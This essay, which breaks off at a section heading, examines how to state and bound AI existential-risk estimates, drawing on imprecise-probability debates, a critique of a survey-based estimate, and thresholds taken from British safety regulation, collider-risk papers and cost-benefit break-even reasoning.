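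Someone who gives a probability distribution over probabilities assigns a weight to each value, as in "there is a 70% chance that the risk is below 3%". She then has to defend the weights and explain what the inner probability refers to. It makes sense if it is the risk given some fact she could discover, such as how hard it is to make powerful AI systems safe. If it is only her degree of belief, she is reporting that she is unsure what she believes. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* accepts this second reading and treats the spread as a sign of how much new information would change her estimate.

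She can also give a probability together with a rating of the evidence behind it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, asks its authors to use two separate scales. The likelihood scale attaches a range of probabilities to each term:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
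| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level by judging the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how much experts agree. "High confidence" does not mean a 90% chance of being right, because confidence is not a probability. If authors give a likelihood without a confidence level, readers should assume the confidence is high.

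On these scales the analyst might write "very unlikely (about 5%), low confidence", because the evidence is thin and the experts disagree. This is more informative than 5% alone, but readers still don't know how far she could be wrong, or in which direction. A reader whose limit for acceptable risk is 0.01% would need her lower bound to know whether she regards 0.005% as a serious possibility.

### Whether a rational person can have a range of credences

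An interval might describe only a disagreement among experts. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that a perfectly rational person's own credence can be a range. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010), where "sharp" means precise, gives the main argument against them.

Elga begins with a case that seems to favour a range of probabilities over a single number. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? No statistics apply, and 54% seems no better than 18% or 91%. More computing power would not help, because the problem is with the evidence. But a lack of evidence does not always make a single number seem arbitrary. You know very little about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but 50% is clearly the right credence.

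The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, holds that the proper response to ambiguous or incomplete evidence is "to refrain from assigning precise probabilities at all". Isaac Levi writes that a numerically exact judgement can be "unwarranted and arbitrary". On their view, a person who reports 5% when the evidence supports only a range has made a mistake, however careful the calculation.

Elga replies that nobody can explain how a person with such a range should act. He imagines two bets on some claim H, which a bookmaker offers one straight after the other:

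- **Bet A:** you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false.
- **Bet B:** you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

You know in advance that you will be offered both bets, you care only about money, and you will learn nothing about H between the offers. If p is your credence in H, the expected gain is 15 − 25p dollars from Bet A and 25p − 10 dollars from Bet B. These gains always add up to $5, because if you take both bets, you win one and lose the other.

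| Credence in H | Expected gain from A | Expected gain from B | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | −$7.50 | $5 |
| 45% | $3.75 | $1.25 | $5 |
| 80% | −$5 | $10 | $5 |

Anyone with a precise credence takes at least one bet, since Bet A is attractive below 60% and Bet B above 40%. Now suppose your credence is the whole range from 10% to 80%. Some values in that range favour taking Bet A and others favour refusing it, so it seems natural that you may do either. The same goes for Bet B. But then you may refuse both and gain nothing, when taking both would have guaranteed you $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that. Levi accepted this consequence and saw no obligation to use the same probability for two separate decisions.

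A defender of ranges could adopt a stricter rule, such as betting according to the midpoint, which is 45% here. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to you. Elga objects that if the evidence is too vague to fix a credence of 45%, it is also too vague to fix a price of $45. A worse problem is that the rule can lead you into a certain loss. Suppose three horses are racing, and your credence that each will win ranges from 10% to 80%. You would pay $45 for a $100 ticket on each horse, so if you judged each ticket separately, you could spend $135 on three tickets that are certain to pay $100 in total.

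Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a different rule in 1982, which is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Elga at first wrote that this rule also lets people refuse both bets, but he withdrew the claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Suppose you follow the rule and think ahead. If you refuse Bet A, you will also refuse Bet B, because its lowest expected value is −$7.50, and end up with nothing. If you take Bet A, you will add Bet B, because that turns a possible expected loss of $5 into a certain gain of $5. You can foresee this, so you take Bet A. However, Elga notes that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid learning something relevant.

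Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. One way is to judge the whole sequence at the start. Taking both bets beats taking neither whatever the chance of H, so a sensible plan rules out refusing both. But if you have refused Bet A anyway, Bet B is then the same gamble it would have been on its own, and your range of probabilities still permits you to refuse it. People who think earlier choices and plans can bind you will see no problem with this, while others will say that only what can still happen should count.

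The dispute continues, partly because it has practical consequences. In July 2026 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum posted a summary of Elga's paper under the same title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. The contributor used it to dismiss the argument that we know too little about the long-run effects of our actions to have an impartial reason to prefer any of them. The contributor's objection was that this argument relies on imprecise probabilities.

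The analyst can make a threshold statement even if Elga is right. His view allows two people with the same evidence to hold different credences, as long as each is precise. She can therefore treat her set P as the credences that reasonable people could have, and claim that all of them exceed her threshold. On his view, she would need a precise credence of her own to act on.

### Whether the ends of a range are arbitrary

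A critic might say that the analyst has replaced one arbitrary number with two. If she can't justify 5% over 6%, how can she justify starting her range at 0.1% rather than 0.08%?

Someone who gives a range of probabilities could say that its ends are vague, a possibility Elga mentions. This is probably true to how people think, but she would still have to describe the vagueness, and any exact description would also be arbitrary. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's method is more explicit. It rates the reliability of each probability distribution, and a person considers only those that are reliable enough. The cut-off is still a choice, but readers can see it and try a stricter or looser one.

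Her best answer is that she doesn't need to know exactly where her range starts. Her limit is 0.01%, so her conclusion is the same whether the range starts at 0.1%, 0.08% or 0.02%. She can choose a floor lower than she thinks necessary and lose only some detail, whereas a point estimate can't be rounded safely in either direction. This answer works only while the floor is well above her limit. If her range started at 0.012%, a small, arbitrary change could reverse her conclusion, and she should not make the claim.

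### When the spread matters

Suppose a laboratory plans an experiment that could cause a disaster. In one version of the story, physicists know that the chance is 5%. In the other, it depends on which of two theories is right. There is a 90% chance that the true theory puts the risk at 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it puts the risk at 49.1%. The average is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 49.1% = 5%

The two versions are equivalent for a single decision made by expected value. If the disaster would cost 100 units, the expected loss is 5 units in both, so a safety measure that removes the risk is worth buying at 3 units but not at 6. In general, if a loss L has probability pᵢ with weight wᵢ, the expected loss is L times the sum of all the wᵢpᵢ. That sum is the mean probability, so the rest of the distribution doesn't affect the decision.

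The difference matters if the laboratory can learn more before acting. Suppose the safety measure costs 3 units and a free test would show which theory is right. If the risk is known to be 5%, the test has nothing to reveal, so the laboratory takes the safety measure at a cost of 3 units. If the laboratory doesn't know which theory is right, it runs the test and takes the measure only if the more dangerous theory is confirmed. Its expected cost falls to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.39 units, so the test is worth 2.61 units.

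The spread also matters if the laboratory runs the experiment many times. Over 20 runs, a known 5% risk each time adds up to a 64% chance of disaster. In the two-theory version the chance is only 12%, because under the likelier theory every run is fairly safe. Surviving the early runs is good evidence that the safer theory is correct, whereas someone who already knows the risk is 5% learns nothing more about it from surviving.

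A third difference is whether the risk is above a given limit. If the limit is 1%, a known 5% risk is above it. In the other version, there is a 90% chance that the physical risk is below 1%, even though anyone betting on a single run should still use 5%. So "the risk is probably below 1%" and "my credence in a disaster is 5%" can both be true, and a reader who hears only one may be badly misled.

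### The test case of "Dissolving AI Risk"

Bates's essay has this structure. Bates entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy that itself estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if humans invent artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans at most intellectual work). Bates asked readers of three online forums about a version of Carlsmith's steps. This version concerned the chance that an AI nobody controls causes a catastrophe if someone invents AGI, with no time limit. Of the 42 people who answered, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert.

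| Step, given that the earlier ones have happened | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic | 62.5% |
| The AI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% |
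| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| **Product** | **18.7%** |

Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. Each multiplied together six answers, one to each question, which could come from different people. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humans have not detected alien civilisations. One low answer makes the product low, so about half the forecasts came out below 3%, though about 5% came out at 50% or more. Bates concluded that humanity more likely than not lives in a world where the risk is below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

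The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, one converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root of the product, where n is the number of forecasts, and converts the result back into a probability. The ordinary mean of the same forecasts is 9.65%, six times as high.

Commenters objected that the geometric mean gives the wrong answer when the forecasts describe different ways the world might be. In the laboratory's two-theory case it gives about 0.2%, although the chance of disaster on a single run is 5%. Somebody who trusted it would sell, for $1, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, and would lose $4 on average. The geometric mean is suited to combining several forecasters' opinions about one event, where it has a good record and is less affected by a single high estimate than the ordinary mean is. But Bates treats the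 5,000 forecasts as possible worlds, each with its own risk, and the overall chance of catastrophe is the ordinary mean of those risks. Bates thought either average was defensible, and replied that the essay was about the distribution rather than any one summary of it.

Mixing different people's answers also lowers the result, even with the ordinary mean. If one forecaster gives 10% at each of six steps and another gives 99%, their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If forecasts are instead built by picking at random between the two at each step, the average falls to 2.6%, and most of the forecasts combine opinions that neither person holds. The survey shows a milder version of this effect. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the mean was about 17.3%, compared with 9.65% after mixing. The low headline figure, a geometric mean of 1.6%, also depends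 heavily on extreme answers. It rose to about 7% when the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question were left out.

The survey also probably did not measure possible worlds. One respondent might think that humanity's survival depends on something like a coin toss, while another thinks there is an even chance that AI is very easy or nearly impossible to make safe. Both would answer 50%, and Bates's questions could not distinguish the first view, a single moderate-risk world, from the second, a world that is either low-risk or high-risk. The spread of the results measures how much 42 people disagreed, which may differ from how uncertain any of them was or should have been.

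Finally, the analysis relies on a single model in which several things must go wrong before disaster occurs. Erik Jenner suspected that the same survey and method would yield much higher risks if the model listed several routes to disaster, and thought this result would be just as biased. The earlier example, with two premises that are each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, shows how this could happen. If both premises must now be true for humanity to survive, the risk is 91% or more in three of the four equally likely cases. An analyst using Bates's reasoning would conclude that humanity probably lives in a very high-risk world, even though the average risk is 75%.

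The distribution can still be useful. Bates recommends spending more to find out whether the risk is high or low, and the laboratory's free test shows why that can be valuable. The experts and the other respondents disagreed most about the fifth step, where the experts' average was 75.9%. Research on whether people could contain a hostile AI might therefore settle more than another survey about the total. But 1.6% should not be taken as anyone's credence in a catastrophe.

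### Explicit models, and an account with no numbers

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* also puts distributions on Carlsmith's steps, but in an interactive model. Users can enter their own estimates, compare them with those of Carlsmith's reviewers, and decide how much weight to give broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of doom have failed. The paper argues that such models focus debate on particular assumptions. Its main example is a long dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off California, in which a shared model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan.

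Widening the uncertainty around Carlsmith's original figures lowers the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly changes the mean, because a few large results offset the many small ones, as in the two-premise example.

This also explains why the method suits questions about alien life better than questions about AI risk. If the galaxy is equally likely to contain a million other civilisations or none, the mean is half a million, but there is a 50% chance that humans are alone. Sandberg and his colleagues wanted to know that chance, which depends on how much of the distribution lies near zero, whereas the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on the mean.

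The two projects create different problems for a threshold statement. Some of Bates's artificial forecasts are around one in a million, and the analyst's claim would fail if her set P included them. She can reasonably leave them out because they arise only from combining incompatible opinions. With a single mean, she has nothing to exclude, but her claim again depends on one number, and she has to trust the weights that produced it.

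A writer can also describe how a catastrophe could happen without giving probabilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does this by borrowing failure analysis from engineering. It breaks a disaster into stages where something dangerous starts, causes real damage, spreads, escapes attempts to stop it, and makes recovery impossible. Each transition needs its own evidence, so proof that an AI system could cause a serious accident is not proof that people would fail to contain it.

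*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a mathematical symbol for the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, but it treats the gap as a concept because nobody has a common unit for the two quantities. A widening gap would not prove that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards might still be more than sufficient. An account like this can show engineers where a safeguard is missing, and it avoids the false precision of a figure like 5%. But the analyst could not use it alone to call the risk unacceptably high, because it contains no probability, not even a lower bound, to compare with her limit of 0.01%.

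## Setting a risk threshold from safety regulation and duties to future people

So far the analyst's limit of 1 in 10,000 has had no source. She could borrow a limit from regulators, who have set them for deadly risks for decades, or derive one from what people alive today owe to future people. Both methods give limits much stricter than hers, but the strictest is billions of times lower than the loosest.

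### Limits on the risk to one person

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote an account of the risks from nuclear power stations after a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield, who had chaired the inquiry into a new station at Sizewell. Many experts thought such risks too uncertain to quantify and too difficult for most people to grasp. HSE recalls that others said ordinary people only wanted to believe there was no risk. It published the account anyway, because it thought the public should have accurate information about industrial risks.

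In HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which dates from 2001, the yearly risk that an activity kills a particular person falls into one of three bands:

| Yearly risk of death | HSE's judgement |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | Unacceptable, apart from exceptional cases |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable |
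| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

HSE chose 1 in a million because it is tiny compared with the risk of dying from any cause, which is about 1 in 100 a year when averaged over a lifetime. The upper limits come instead from international agreements and from the activities that are hardest to control, and most British industries stay far below them. In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the limit for workers. The upper limits therefore reflect both what the most dangerous industries can achieve and what people ought to accept.

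A risk just under the upper limit is not automatically acceptable, because a company in the middle band has to keep looking for ways to reduce it. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, reduces this duty to what more the company could do and why it has not done it. The company may refuse a safety measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a new valve would prevent an average of 0.2 deaths over its working life. HSE then valued each death avoided at £1.65 million, so the benefit is £330,000. The company might have to fit the valve even if it cost several times that amount, and HSE mentions a suggested maximum of ten times, or £3.3 million here.

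Other industries use different units. The British nuclear rules that Koessler and colleagues cite set limits per plant-year, with the same figures as HSE's limits for the public. The American aviation limit of one in a billion looks far stricter because it is per flight-hour. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year would reach three in a million over the year, which is close to HSE's lower limit.

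Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers measure how often the parts fail and calculate how often they would fail together. If a crash requires two independent systems to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of a crash is one in 10 billion per hour. This method works because the parts have long records and engineers can check for causes that would disable both systems at once.

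### Limits on accidents that kill many people

If the analyst applied HSE's public limit to extinction, she would allow an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, because each person's risk of dying from extinction equals the risk of extinction itself. Everyone would then face the same danger as someone living beside a chemical plant at the legal limit. This seems far too lenient, because extinction would kill everyone, not just threaten a neighbourhood.

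Regulators deal with this by also looking at societal risk, the relationship between how often accidents happen and how many people they affect. They plot the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N, which gives an FN-curve. The limit drawn on the same graph slopes downwards, so accidents with larger death tolls have to be rarer.

HSE gives only one point on such a line. It regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit comes from studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the studies, and after improvements to the site, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. An advisory committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous goods.

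To extend this point to other death tolls, one has to choose how steeply the limit falls:

F(N) = 1/5,000 × (50/N)ᵃ

An accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times as rare if a is 1, and a hundred times as rare if a is 2. HSE's guidance for inspectors used 1. The Netherlands has long used 2 in a guideline for dangerous installations, which starts much lower, at 1 in 100,000 a year for ten deaths. The table extends all three lines to the present world population of about 8 billion.

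| Limit on yearly frequency | 50 deaths | 1,000 deaths | 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| British point, a = 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| British point, a = 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2 million | 7.8 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Dutch guideline, a = 2 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in a billion | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ |

The first figure in the last column is about one in 800 billion. At 1,000 deaths, which is within the range of real industrial disasters, the British line with an exponent of 1 is 10,000 times as permissive as the Dutch one. At 8 billion deaths, raising the exponent from 1 to 2 lowers the British limit by a factor of 160 million.

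The exponent expresses a view about how bad large disasters are. With an exponent of 1, the frequency multiplied by the number of deaths is 0.01 a year everywhere on the line, so each death counts equally whether people die together or separately. With an exponent of 2, the badness of an accident grows with the square of the death toll. An accident that kills 1,000 people is then as bad as 400 accidents that kill 50 each, which would kill 20,000 people in total. A large disaster may do extra harm by destroying a community or overwhelming its hospitals, but it is hard to believe that this harm is as bad as 19,000 more deaths. HSE notes that researchers have questioned such explicit weighting, and HSE came to prefer the expected number of deaths as a measure.

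Unlike industrial accidents, extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. That might justify a limit well below the first line in the table. But this reason is unrelated to how communities recover from industrial accidents, so an exponent chosen for those accidents is no basis for deciding how much stricter the limit should be.

The extrapolation is also doubtful because it multiplies the death toll by 160 million, starting from a political judgement about one industrial area. HSE says its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Raising the exponent from 1 to 1.1 also makes the limit for extinction more than six times as strict, and nobody can justify an exponent that precisely.

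The criterion also applies to each site separately, and a country can have many sites that meet it. If a thousand laboratories each posed a yearly extinction risk at the limit, humanity would face a thousand times that risk. Someone setting a threshold for extinction risk has to decide whether it applies to one experiment, one company or everything people do.

### Compton's three in a million

The best-known threshold for a global catastrophe comes from the Second World War, when scientists at Los Alamos considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. She reported that he had decided not to proceed with the tests if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

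Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any calculation could have produced Compton's figure. The Los Alamos physicists argued from established physics that it was unreasonable to expect a runaway reaction. They acknowledged a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way, but their analysis contained no estimate of the risk and nothing from which to derive one. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

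Bethe was talking about the size of the risk, not how much risk Compton would have accepted. Kent knows of no attempt by Compton to correct the interview, and infers that Compton probably did say that three in a million was about the most he could accept, and meant it. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that is an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. Compton would have been accepting this risk once, during a war, to help his side obtain the bomb. HSE notes that people may tolerate different risks in peace and war, so even a reliable account of Compton's limit would not automatically apply to a civilian project.

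### Kent's derivation from radiation policy

Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, wanted a threshold for particle collider experiments that physicists had not chosen for themselves. He started from British policy on nuclear waste:

1. The National Radiological Protection Board required operators of waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below 1 in a million a year for the people most exposed. It set a separate limit of 1 in a million for unlikely natural events that could cause such harm.
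2. The most exposed group usually has between a few and a few hundred members, and the events in question would typically kill fewer than ten. Kent takes five deaths as representative, so the policy forbids a risk above 1 in a million a year of killing about five people.
3. Killing N people is at least N times as bad as killing one. The world population was then about 6 billion, or 1.2 billion times five.
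4. The risk of killing everyone should therefore be at least 1.2 billion times smaller than 1 in a million. This gives about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year, which Kent rounds to 10⁻¹⁵.

Kent thinks the limit should be much lower still, because people are usually willing to pay extra to avoid the worst outcomes. But the result depends heavily on the starting point. If Kent had started with a group of 300 people instead of five, the limit would have been 60 times as high. HSE's criterion for industrial sites, scaled up proportionally to today's population, gives a limit about 2,000 times as high as the one from radiation policy. Both rules come from British authorities and count each death equally, but HSE's allows 0.01 expected deaths a year and the radiation rule allows 0.000005. The gap may be partly because HSE's figure marks the edge of what is tolerable, while the radiation board's 1 in a million is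 also the point at which operators can stop trying to improve.

Kent also asks how many certain deaths would be acceptable for an experiment to go ahead. He guesses that most people would accept no more than about ten from the Brookhaven collider, which was due to run for ten years. Ten expected deaths among 6 billion people correspond to a catastrophe risk of 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ over the ten years, or 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year. That is about 170,000 times the annual limit of 10⁻¹⁵ that the same paper derives from radiation policy, although both figures count deaths the same way. The ten-death figure already allows for the experiment's benefits, because people consider them when deciding how many deaths to accept. The comparison with radiation policy leaves them out, and Kent accepts that a cost-benefit analysis might permit a risk higher than 10⁻¹⁵.

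A physicist responsible for the safety review of another collider called it "absurd" to multiply a tiny probability by the world population. A one in 50 million risk sounds trivial to an individual, and Kent compares it to an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. But someone who would refuse to kill 120 people for certain, and who thinks a gamble with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad, should also refuse a one in 50 million chance of killing 6 billion. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject one of the two premises. Some people reject the second, because they think people who will certainly die have a stronger claim than people who will almost certainly be unharmed.

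### Counting people who do not exist yet

Kent's 10⁻¹⁵ counts only people alive now. For future people he offers a rough calculation, with a population of 10 billion living 100-year lives for the billion years that the Earth may remain habitable:

10¹⁰ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁷ lives

This is 10 million times the population he assumes, so the limit falls by the same factor, to 10⁻²² a year. The calculation leaves out possible settlement of other planets, which would increase the number of lives, and depends on humanity having a reasonable chance of lasting as long as the Earth does. If humanity would last only another million years anyway, the number of lives is a thousand times smaller and the limit rises to about 10⁻¹⁹ a year.

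The radiation board required that future people receive at least as much protection as people alive today. It had in mind people who will live near buried waste, and who will exist whether or not it leaks. Extinction would instead prevent future people from existing. Kent thinks that loss would fall both on the people who never live and on the present generation, which would have no successors, but he concedes that both views have difficulties. He suggests testing one's view by asking whether the death of everyone would be far worse than the death of almost everyone. Someone who says no doesn't need a threshold stricter than 10⁻¹⁵, because nearly the same number of people die in both cases.

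Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, starts from duties instead of existing regulations. Tonn derives numerical limits on extinction risk from three criteria: fairness, unfinished business and maintaining options. Roughly, the present generation should treat later ones fairly, should not end what humanity has yet to complete, and should leave later people free to choose their own path. All of the limits are 10⁻²⁰ or lower.

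Deriving a numerical risk limit from a duty such as fairness requires assumptions about how much risk is fair and how many people have a claim to protection. Suppose that the acceptable risk for one life is 1 in a million and that extinction would prevent 10¹⁴ lives, the number Kent's assumptions give for a million years. Dividing the acceptable risk by the number of lives gives a limit of 10⁻²⁰. This is a simple way to reach a number of that size, not Tonn's own derivation. With a future of only 10,000 years, the same calculation gives 10⁻¹⁸. People who agree about the duty can therefore set very different limits because they expect humanity to last for different lengths of time.

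The duties could also support a less extreme limit. Future people may have an interest in inheriting knowledge and wealth, and a generation that gave up every activity with a conceivable risk of extinction would leave them fewer options in other respects. A duty to maintain options therefore has to account for what future people would lose under a very strict limit.

### Comparing the limits with natural risks

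Kent considers a large asteroid impact the largest natural extinction risk that scientists can estimate reasonably well. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Such an impact might not kill every human, so Kent puts the yearly risk of extinction from such impacts between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹.

| Proposed limit | Yearly risk | Compared with an asteroid risk of 10⁻⁹ |
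|---|---|---|
| Kent, ten certain deaths over ten years | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 times lower |
| British industrial criterion, a = 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 800 times lower |
| Kent, radiation policy | 10⁻¹⁵ | a million times lower |
| Kent, with future lives | 10⁻²² | 10 trillion times lower |

Tonn's 10⁻²⁰ is 100 billion times lower than 10⁻⁹. If it applied to a century instead of a year, that ratio would change by only a factor of 100.

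Some people at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discussed using natural risk as the standard. Under this "asteroid test", an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is below about 10⁻⁹ a year or, in a stricter version, far below that. The test has some appeal because a risk much smaller than the one people already face barely changes their prospects. HSE reasons similarly when it compares its lower limit of 1 in a million with the background risk of death. That limit is a ten-thousandth of the background risk, and the same fraction of the asteroid risk would be 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹³.

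Kent finds the asteroid test unconvincing. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes. The existence of one danger doesn't justify adding another that people could easily avoid. The asteroid risk is also partly avoidable, since people can look for asteroids and might be able to deflect them. If humanity reduced that risk a thousandfold, the test would forbid experiments that it used to allow, even though they would be no more dangerous than before.

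This is a good argument against treating the natural rate as permission to impose risk, but the comparison is still useful. If a society insists on a risk no higher than 10⁻²⁰ from colliders while spending little to reduce a risk of 10⁻⁹ from asteroids, it could probably save more lives in expectation by moving some of its effort from colliders to asteroids.

The natural extinction rate is uncertain, because asteroids are only one possible cause. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years. If the yearly risk of natural extinction had been 1 in 100,000, they would have had about a 5% chance of surviving that long, so a much higher rate is implausible. The chance would have been 74% at a rate of 1 in a million and almost 100% at 1 in a billion, so survival so far cannot distinguish well between those two rates. Humans also could not have observed their own extinction, whatever the rate.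 An asteroid test based on the total natural risk might therefore be much more lenient than 10⁻⁹.

### Whether anyone could show that a limit is met

Kent expects critics to call his limits "impossibly Utopian", since collider experiments and many other activities might have to stop. He replies that regulators already use limits of 1 in a million, and that careful research could often show a particular risk to be much smaller than its current upper bound. At Brookhaven, further theoretical work and a cautious experimental programme could almost certainly have lowered the bound this way. He accepts that some interesting experiments might have to wait or never happen. He also agrees that people would have to reconsider the limits if nobody could apply them consistently.

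A more basic difficulty with showing that a risk is below 10⁻¹⁵ is that the safety argument may be wrong. If an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the risk of catastrophe in the flawed case has to be below 10⁻¹², which the argument cannot show. Five independent arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, would be enough even if catastrophe were certain once they all failed. Meeting Tonn's limit would take seven such arguments. But arguments about the same experiment tend to share assumptions. Kent points out that the astronomical evidence for the collider's safety relies on some of the same theory as the direct arguments from physics, so one mistake could undermine both.

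*Preventing the Next Mass Extinction*, which extends an ethical framework for human extinction to other species, concludes that humanity meets the standard for its own extinction "by chance, not by design". This is hard to reconcile with a limit anywhere near 10⁻²⁰, because by Kent's figures asteroids alone pose a far greater risk. The paper also calls for much more work on methods for estimating such probabilities. Without those methods, it is very hard to support a claim that so strict a standard has been met.

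A limit can be useful for identifying risks that exceed it even if nobody can show they have met it. The analyst's lowest figure is 0.1% by 2070, which is over 300 times Compton's limit and far above the others, so she can call the risk unacceptably high without deciding between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻²². But if she adopts 10⁻¹⁵, someone who puts the risk at one in a billion would also have to call it unacceptably high. Readers then learn almost nothing from her statement about how dangerous she thinks AI is, and a sceptic can agree that the risk exceeds the limit but dismiss the limit as unreasonable.

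A very strict limit is also a poor guide to which activities to permit. If no activity can pass, the limit cannot distinguish a reckless project from a careful one, and a company gains nothing by reducing its risk from one in a thousand to one in a billion. HSE avoids this problem by combining its upper limits with a duty to keep reducing risks as far as is reasonably practicable. *Human extinction risk and uncertainty* (Tonn and Stiefel, 2014) describes patterns of lower and upper probabilities for extinction over 1,000 years and six levels of action, from doing nothing to reorganising whole economies as if for war. Under a scheme like this, society can respond more strongly to a risk far above the limit than to one slightly above it.

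### Limiting the release of Martian material

Space agencies that plan to bring rocks back from Mars have to consider whether the samples might contain organisms that could harm life on Earth. Nobody knows whether Mars has life, and there is no record of harm from Martian organisms from which to estimate a probability. Nevertheless, in 2012 an expert group of the European Science Foundation recommended that a mission have less than a one in a million chance of releasing even a single unsterilised particle of 0.01 micrometres or larger into the Earth's environment.

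The limit applies to the release of a particle, which engineers can study by testing seals and simulating crash landings. They don't need to estimate the danger of a Martian microbe. The probability of harm is

P(harm) = P(release) × P(harm | release)

The second factor cannot exceed 1, so a mission that meets the limit keeps the total below one in a million even on the most pessimistic view of Martian life. Most scientists would expect the second factor to be small, which would make the true risk much lower.

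An analyst can use this approach whenever a catastrophe can happen only after an earlier event that engineers can measure and prevent, but it does not show how much risk remains. If an analyst treats Kent's 10⁻¹⁵ as the limit for a whole Mars mission, and engineers can guarantee only that the chance of a release is one in a million, the limit is still not shown to be met. The analyst would also have to show that a released particle has less than a one in a billion chance of causing a global catastrophe, and nobody knew how to estimate that probability.

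## Setting a risk threshold by weighing benefits against harms

Risk limits taken from safety regulation or from duties to future people mostly leave out what people could gain by taking a risk. An economist would start with those gains and ask how likely a catastrophe has to be before the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a project brings a benefit B if it succeeds and a loss L if it ends in catastrophe, both compared with not going ahead. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the expected gain is

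(1 − p)B − pL

This is positive only while p is below

p* = B/(B + L)

which is the break-even probability.

| Size of the loss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 10 times the benefit | 1 in 11, or 9.1% |
| 1,000 times the benefit | 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 times the benefit | about 1 in a million, or 0.0001% |

When the loss is much larger than the benefit, p* is close to B/L, so a catastrophe ten times as bad makes the limit about ten times as strict. The analyst's limit of 1 in 10,000 is the break-even probability for someone who thinks the catastrophe would be 9,999 times as bad as success would be good. To defend the limit this way, she has to argue for that ratio.

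Counting future generations can raise the ratio of L to B enormously, but only if they would get the benefit without the project. Suppose the catastrophe would be ten times as bad for people alive now as success would be good for them, and that it would also prevent 10¹⁴ future lives, about 12,500 for each person alive. If later generations would become just as rich without the project, only people alive now gain from it, so L is about 125,000 times B and the break-even probability falls to about 1 in 125,000. If the project is the only way to get the benefit, and every later generation would share it, B grows in proportion to L and the break-even probability stays at 9.1%.

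The answer also depends on the alternative. People who decline to build something now may build it later, when they know how to do it more safely. If waiting lowers the risk from p₁ to p₂ but costs D in delayed benefits, waiting is better when

(p₁ − p₂)(B + L) > D

A 5% risk can be below the break-even probability and still be foolish to take if a short delay would cut it to 1%.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

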